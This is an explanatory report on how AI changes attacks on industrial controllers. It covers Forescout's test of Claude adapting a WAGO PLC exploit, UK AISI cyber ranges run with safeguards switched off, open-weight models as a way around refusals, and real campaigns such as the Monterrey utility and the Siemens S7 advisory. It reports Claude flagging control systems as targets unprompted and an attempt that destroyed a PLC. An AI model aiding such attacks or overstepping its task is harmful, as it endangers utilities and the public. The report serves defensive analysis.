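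AI does much less to make these attacks profitable. A cheap exploit for a PLC is worth little to a criminal who can earn more by locking a company's Windows servers. It is worth more to attackers who want to cause disruption for political reasons, because they don't need to make money from it. The evidence on criminals is therefore only weak reassurance about hacktivists and small states, for whom the cost of expertise may have been the main obstacle.

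Some of these barriers are falling without AI. Manufacturers increasingly build their devices on shared software, such as the runtime system CODESYS, which supports at least 360 types of device. Newer industrial devices also have more memory and often run Linux, for which attackers already have tools. Dodson and colleagues predicted that such changes would attract more criminals. They also point out that one skilled person can quickly change the threat. After Mirai's author published its code, people who could not have written it used it to build their own networks of infected machines.

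### From unpatched to exploitable

Attackers are known to have exploited few industrial vulnerabilities. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026), a press release from a security vendor, counts 2,203 industrial vulnerabilities rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025, of which only 29 (1.3%) were confirmed to have been exploited in the real world. Dragos puts the actively exploited share at 4% for 2025. It judged that only 2% or 3% of vulnerabilities needed immediate action (its two publications differ) and that 27% needed none. Both companies sell help with deciding which vulnerabilities matter, so they benefit from reporting that most do not. But security vendors also benefit when the threat looks large, and these figures make it look smaller.

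The true share of serious flaws that attackers have exploited is probably higher than 1.3%, because many plants would not notice an attack. Dragos found adequate monitoring of the industrial network in only 46% of its assessments, and 30% of its incident investigations began with a malfunction that the owner could not explain. Past exploitation also depended on how much work an exploit took. AI could make more of the other 98.7% usable by reducing that work, if the effort is what put attackers off. It would change less if attackers could not reach the devices or had easier ways in.

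Attackers often have easier ways in than firmware flaws. Rodda and Mavroudis recount that in 2024 the FrostyGoop malware cut off heating in Ukrainian apartment buildings by sending commands over Modbus, a protocol that does not check who sent them. A firmware flaw can give an attacker deeper control than Modbus does, but patching one would not have stopped commands like these.

Attackers can also get in through the ordinary software around the controllers. Huff and colleagues classified only two entries in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities as industrial control software. The other entries that could affect OT concern products such as Windows, browsers and firewalls. Of all the OT-relevant entries, 73.6% can be exploited without any action by a user, such as opening an attachment. The patch lag of a PLC therefore understates some risks and overstates others, and a plant with old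 PLCs and well-maintained workstations could be safer than one with newer PLCs and poorly maintained workstations.

### Protections that do not need a patch

Network segmentation divides a plant's network into zones and allows only necessary connections between them. A firewall might let the operator's workstation connect to the pump controller and block every other computer. An attacker on the office network then cannot send the controller a malformed message that would take it over, even if it is never patched. The protection fails if the attacker takes over the workstation, because the firewall allows the workstation's connections to the controller.

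Dragos found weak separation between office and industrial networks in 81% of its assessments. In 73% of the incidents it has investigated, attackers had compromised credentials for remote access or for the gateway computers that lead into the industrial network. Both figures come from Dragos's own clients, and the incident figure covers only places where defenses had already failed, so neither describes the average plant.

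Cost is one obstacle. Dodson and colleagues note that a basic security appliance can cost as much as the controller it protects, and an owner usually needs one at each end of the connection. They think it may be reasonable for a small operator who has never seen an attack on a similar plant not to pay. That becomes less reasonable if, as Murphy and Stone expect, AI makes small plants worth attacking.

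An intrusion prevention system can block an exploit before it reaches the device by inspecting network traffic and dropping messages that match a known attack. This is also called virtual patching. *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (Lee, 2026) recommends combining virtual patching with network segmentation and close monitoring. Lee writes for Talos, the security research group of Cisco, which sells intrusion prevention systems.

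The owner can update a filter without stopping the plant, so one new rule can protect a hundred PLCs that would otherwise wait until the annual shutdown for a patch. But someone has to know about an exploit to write a rule against it, so a filter of known exploits may miss one that an AI system has just discovered. It also cannot easily detect a harmful command that looks like a normal one, such as an instruction to stop a pump.

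Owners often have to work out alternatives to patching for themselves. Huff and colleagues found that 13.4% of catalog entries had specific alternatives and 5% had advice too general to act on. For 70.4%, the vendor's advisory offered no alternative, and 11.3% had no advisory. The researchers rated more than half of the techniques they derived themselves as highly effective. User training did poorly because most of the attacks don't require a mistake by a user.

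Owners can often take a device off the public internet faster than they can patch it. *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, argues that when patching within days is impossible, how long a device stays exposed is the one timeline its owner controls. It cites CISA's view that AI agents change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics. If so, making a controller unreachable also protects it from faster attackers, at least until they find a way through the networks around it.

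If every barrier fails, staff may still be able to run the plant by hand, opening valves and starting pumps without the control system. Manual operation limits the damage whatever flaw the attacker used, even a previously unknown one, but it requires enough trained people and equipment that still has manual controls. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

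The survey figure appears in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, published it in November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure operators, government and the security field. The coalition argues that keeping essential services running through an attack should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. Its 18 recommendations include protections for legacy and unpatchable equipment, stronger requirements for secure design, and more money for operators who cannot afford security. The security industry would gain from much of that spending, though a utility that trained its staff to run the pumps by hand would need to buy little from the industry.

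## Tests and incidents: what AI adds to attacks on industrial systems

Criminals have mostly ignored industrial controllers, partly because an exploit for one model seldom works on another and adapting it takes an expert. In a test of how far AI removes that obstacle, published around September 1, 2026, Forescout researchers used Anthropic's Claude to adapt an existing exploit from one programmable logic controller (PLC) to a related model. They succeeded, but Claude needed a great deal of expert help, and an attempt to extend the attack permanently disabled the PLC.

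### Adapting an exploit to another controller

Both PLCs were made by WAGO. The flaw, known since 2021, is in a networking component that several products share, and it lets an attacker run code on the device without a password. Forescout had already written a working exploit for the first model. The researchers gave Claude that exploit, a copy of the second model's firmware and a connection to a physical unit. Claude could run analysis tools and try its own code. It didn't have the firmware's source code or a debugger, which would have shown what the PLC was doing when an attempt failed.

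Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to confirm the flaw in one session, but in the next it found the vulnerable code and crashed the PLC. Taking control of the PLC was harder and took much longer. Claude followed false leads, analyzed unrelated code and several times reached the limit on how much text it could process at once. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6 with a larger limit, told it to ask for help when unsure, and showed it exactly where the flaw occurs. They then analyzed parts of the firmware with Claude until it worked out why its attempts kept failing.

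This last stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of session time, spread over several days, and $535.74 in model usage, not counting the earlier stage or the researchers' own time. Once Claude had control of the PLC, it produced two working variants in 12 minutes, each of which made the PLC send a harmless network message. The researchers then tried to build an implant for controlling the PLC remotely, and one of Claude's attempts overwrote permanent memory and destroyed the device. Forescout accepts that the same researcher could arguably have adapted the original exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and without destroying the PLC.

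In this test, the variety of industrial hardware still gave some protection. Most of the effort went into details specific to the second model, and an attacker would have to repeat at least part of that work for a third. The two PLCs were also closely related and ran the same version of the vulnerable software. A controller from another manufacturer, with a different processor and operating system, would probably have been harder to attack.

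The model's cost is not much of a barrier. If the new exploit worked on 300 exposed devices, $536 would come to less than $2 per device. The scarce resource was the researcher, who knew the flaw well and could tell when Claude was wrong. Stronger models may need less of that help. Forescout names Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of frontier models but used two others, so the test may understate what the best models could already do.

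Results on other targets suggest that models are improving quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on FrontierCyber, a test in which models look for previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category. These rates combine many kinds of target, so they do not show how well GPT-6 Astra would do against a PLC.

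Whether the destroyed PLC counts as a failure depends on the attacker's aim. It would be useless to someone who wanted a hidden foothold, but it might satisfy a saboteur who wanted to stop a pump, at least until the utility installed a spare. Forescout concludes from it that the more immediate risk is an AI agent accidentally damaging plant equipment it has permission to work on.

The test also hinted that old firmware contains undiscovered flaws. When the researchers first asked Claude to find the known flaw, it pointed to a different piece of code. They reviewed that code by hand and concluded that it might contain a separate, previously unidentified vulnerability, which they set aside to investigate later. This single finding is unconfirmed, but it took only a two-sentence request to a publicly available model.

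### Attacks on simulated networks

Many attackers reach industrial equipment through ordinary office computers, and AI has improved faster at attacking those computers than at attacking the equipment itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this progress with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models defeated its hardest range in every run they completed.

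AISI built the Zero Energy range over five months with the security firm SpecterOps. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network follows many recommended defensive practices. Earlier AISI ranges contained a deliberately weak path for the model to find, but this one had none. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

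Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with hacking, no defenders were trying to catch the intruder, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, not a power company as its name might suggest, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. AISI has used another range, Cooling Tower, to simulate an attack on an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 did not complete Cooling Tower when AISI tested it, and no earlier model had either, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete it in a round of tests reported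 in May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

| Range | What it simulates | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview: 6 of 10; GPT-5.5: 2 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A 7-step attack on an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10; GPT-5.5: none |
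| Zero Energy | An attack on a hardened company network with no planted weakness | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

With only three successes in ten runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If it were 30%, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, though at a real plant someone might notice the failures. AISI says that its ranges have lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts, and that its experts arranged the networks' vulnerabilities into a chain. Cooling Tower therefore shows that a model can sometimes carry an attack through to industrial controls when a route exists, but not how many real plants have such a route.

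Zero Energy is more informative about isolation than about slow patching. Many plants rely on a well-defended office network to keep intruders away from controllers they never update, and the OpenAI models took over a network of roughly that kind. But if AI can also break into well-maintained networks, slow patching makes less difference to who gets attacked. A properly segmented plant would have another barrier between its office network and its controllers, and a security team might have caught the models during the 15 hours they needed.

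Attackers who use OpenAI's public models will run into these safeguards, but they can avoid them by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and it later measured a smaller gap. The later measurements covered progress only up to February 2026, and AISI warns that they do not predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps since then. If open-weight models do, many more attackers could soon have the abilities seen in the Zero Energy test.

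### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

AI has already found serious flaws faster than developers can fix them. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had disclosed about 530 serious flaws from its AI scan of open-source software, and maintainers had patched 75 of them, or about 14%. Some of the others may have remained unpatched only because maintainers need time to check a report and write a fix.

These figures apply only indirectly to industrial devices. Anthropic scanned code that anyone can read, whereas most PLC manufacturers keep their firmware private, and Forescout's test showed how much harder Claude's work became without source code. The count also stops when a maintainer writes a patch, so it leaves out how long owners take to install it, which is the main problem with PLCs.

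Industrial devices contain third-party software, including the flawed component in Forescout's test. As with Heartbleed, a fix for such a component has to pass through each device manufacturer before owners can install it, so a backlog at the component's developer delays every later step. But an owner who waits ten years to update a PLC gains little from a patch written three months sooner.

A backlog of privately disclosed flaws is dangerous only if attackers find the same flaws themselves. Attackers have begun to use AI for this sort of work. Forescout cites a May 2026 report in which Google described what it believed to be the first real attack to use an AI-generated exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The known cases involving industrial systems have been less advanced.

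### AI in real attacks

In January 2026, hackers broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, as part of a campaign against Mexican government organizations. VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems* summarizes Dragos's finding that the attackers used commercial AI tools to plan their work, write scripts, map the network and identify OT. They did not get into the OT. No controller flaw, old or new, played a part in the outcome, and the controllers caused no physical effects.

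According to Claw Times, Dragos found that Claude picked out the industrial systems as a valuable target without anyone asking it to. The attackers did not seem to have much industrial expertise. Some utilities may have been safe until now because intruders on their office networks did not recognize the control systems or did not care about them, and an AI system that points them out weakens that protection. In this case the control network's defenses held, although the attackers might have done better with a stronger model or more persistence.

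*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026), a joint advisory from CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency, warns that attackers are using AI to write scripts aimed at Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in the United States. The targets range from the old S7-200 series to current models, including safety controllers. The attackers use internet scanning services to find exposed PLCs that run outdated software or have weak protection. Their scripts, which they disguise as ordinary monitoring tools, can read and change a controller's data and its control program.

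The attackers do not appear to need new flaws. They can use known ones, and some devices still have default passwords or hardly any authentication. 1898 & Co.'s *Active Threat Targeting Siemens S7 Series Programmable Logic Controllers* notes that the advisory names no new vulnerability and concerns a change in what attackers can do. The agencies say that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed to develop attack tools, but they do not measure the reduction.

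The advisory reports no physical damage but lists disrupted processes, broken equipment and safety incidents as possible consequences. The attackers both read data from controllers and wrote data to them, which the agencies say may have been reconnaissance, testing or preparation for a later attack. Overall, the agencies judge that the attackers are learning about their targets and improving their tools to be able to disrupt operations in the future.

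The scripts in the advisory were an easier task for AI than the exploit Forescout tested, for which it found that Claude needed constant expert help. The scripts use public software to exchange ordinary commands with a PLC, so writing them is close to everyday programming, at which AI models are very good. Forescout's exploit had to corrupt a device's memory in exactly the right way, without source code. AI therefore currently helps most with attacks that were already fairly easy.

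Slow patching still matters for these easier attacks. If AI lets more people use flaws that have been public for years, every unpatched PLC on the internet has more potential attackers, even if AI finds no new flaws in it. An owner could stop many of these attackers without patching, by disconnecting the PLC from the internet or changing a default password.

Attackers have also reached controllers by simple means. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' threat research group Unit 42, describes a long campaign against water, wastewater and energy organizations in the United States and Britain. Unit 42 found that the attackers had moved from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls, and that they relied on PLCs and other equipment that anyone could reach from the internet. Forescout says that recent attacks on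 exposed PLCs at US water facilities disrupted operations without sophisticated exploits.

No documented case in which AI helped has produced known physical effects, but attackers have caused disruption through exposed devices alone. Exposure is the more urgent problem for most owners. Still, sophisticated exploits could cause harm that simple commands cannot. In earlier research, Forescout adapted its original exploit to show how an attacker might defeat a movable bridge's safety system. At the time, it advised most organizations not to prioritize defending against such attacks because they took so much skill. It now recommends reconsidering that advice as AI lowers the skill required.

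### Uses of AI for defense

Manufacturers have some advantages over attackers when using AI to examine controllers. They have the source code and can run a debugger. Claude had neither, which made its task much harder. Manufacturers could also use AI to check which of their products contain a flawed component. Claude did something similar when it confirmed that a known flaw affected the second WAGO model, although the original advisory had already listed that model's firmware as vulnerable. Owners could have used similar checks for ProConOS, because vulnerability records named only one of many affected manufacturers.

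Finding and fixing more flaws this way would mainly improve new products, because most PLCs already in service will never receive the fixes. Owners of those PLCs could benefit more from AI that helps them choose and maintain other protections. Forescout recommends using AI to sort through firmware and advisories, write rules for detecting attacks and find exposed devices. It did not measure how well AI does these jobs, and it warns that the false leads and unsafe assumptions in its own test could also affect defensive tools.

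Some AI-assisted attacks may be easy to notice. Forescout expects unreliable exploits to leave signs such as repeated crashes, and the US agencies advise owners to look for connections at odd hours and activity that looks automated. AI could help a small utility review these signals continuously, but only if the utility collects them. Dragos found adequate monitoring in fewer than half of its assessments.

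Deciding whether AI should respond to an attack by itself is harder. Forescout argues that defenders who require human approval for every action may fall behind if attackers can run many operations in parallel. It suggests that owners decide in advance which responses to automate, within what limits, and how to reverse them. But a wrong response can disrupt a plant. For example, blocking a suspicious connection might also cut operators off from the pumps they are supervising. An owner might therefore reasonably automate alerts but have staff make any changes to the control network.

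Defenders also need access to capable models. AI companies have given selected organizations early access to their strongest models for defensive work, but one complaint is that these programs favored IT firms. If so, makers of industrial controllers started looking for flaws later, even though their customers wait longest for fixes. Industrial owners still benefit when IT firms find flaws in operating systems, browsers and firewalls, because attackers often pass through these to reach a plant's controllers. A utility can also usually patch an office computer without shutting down its pumps.
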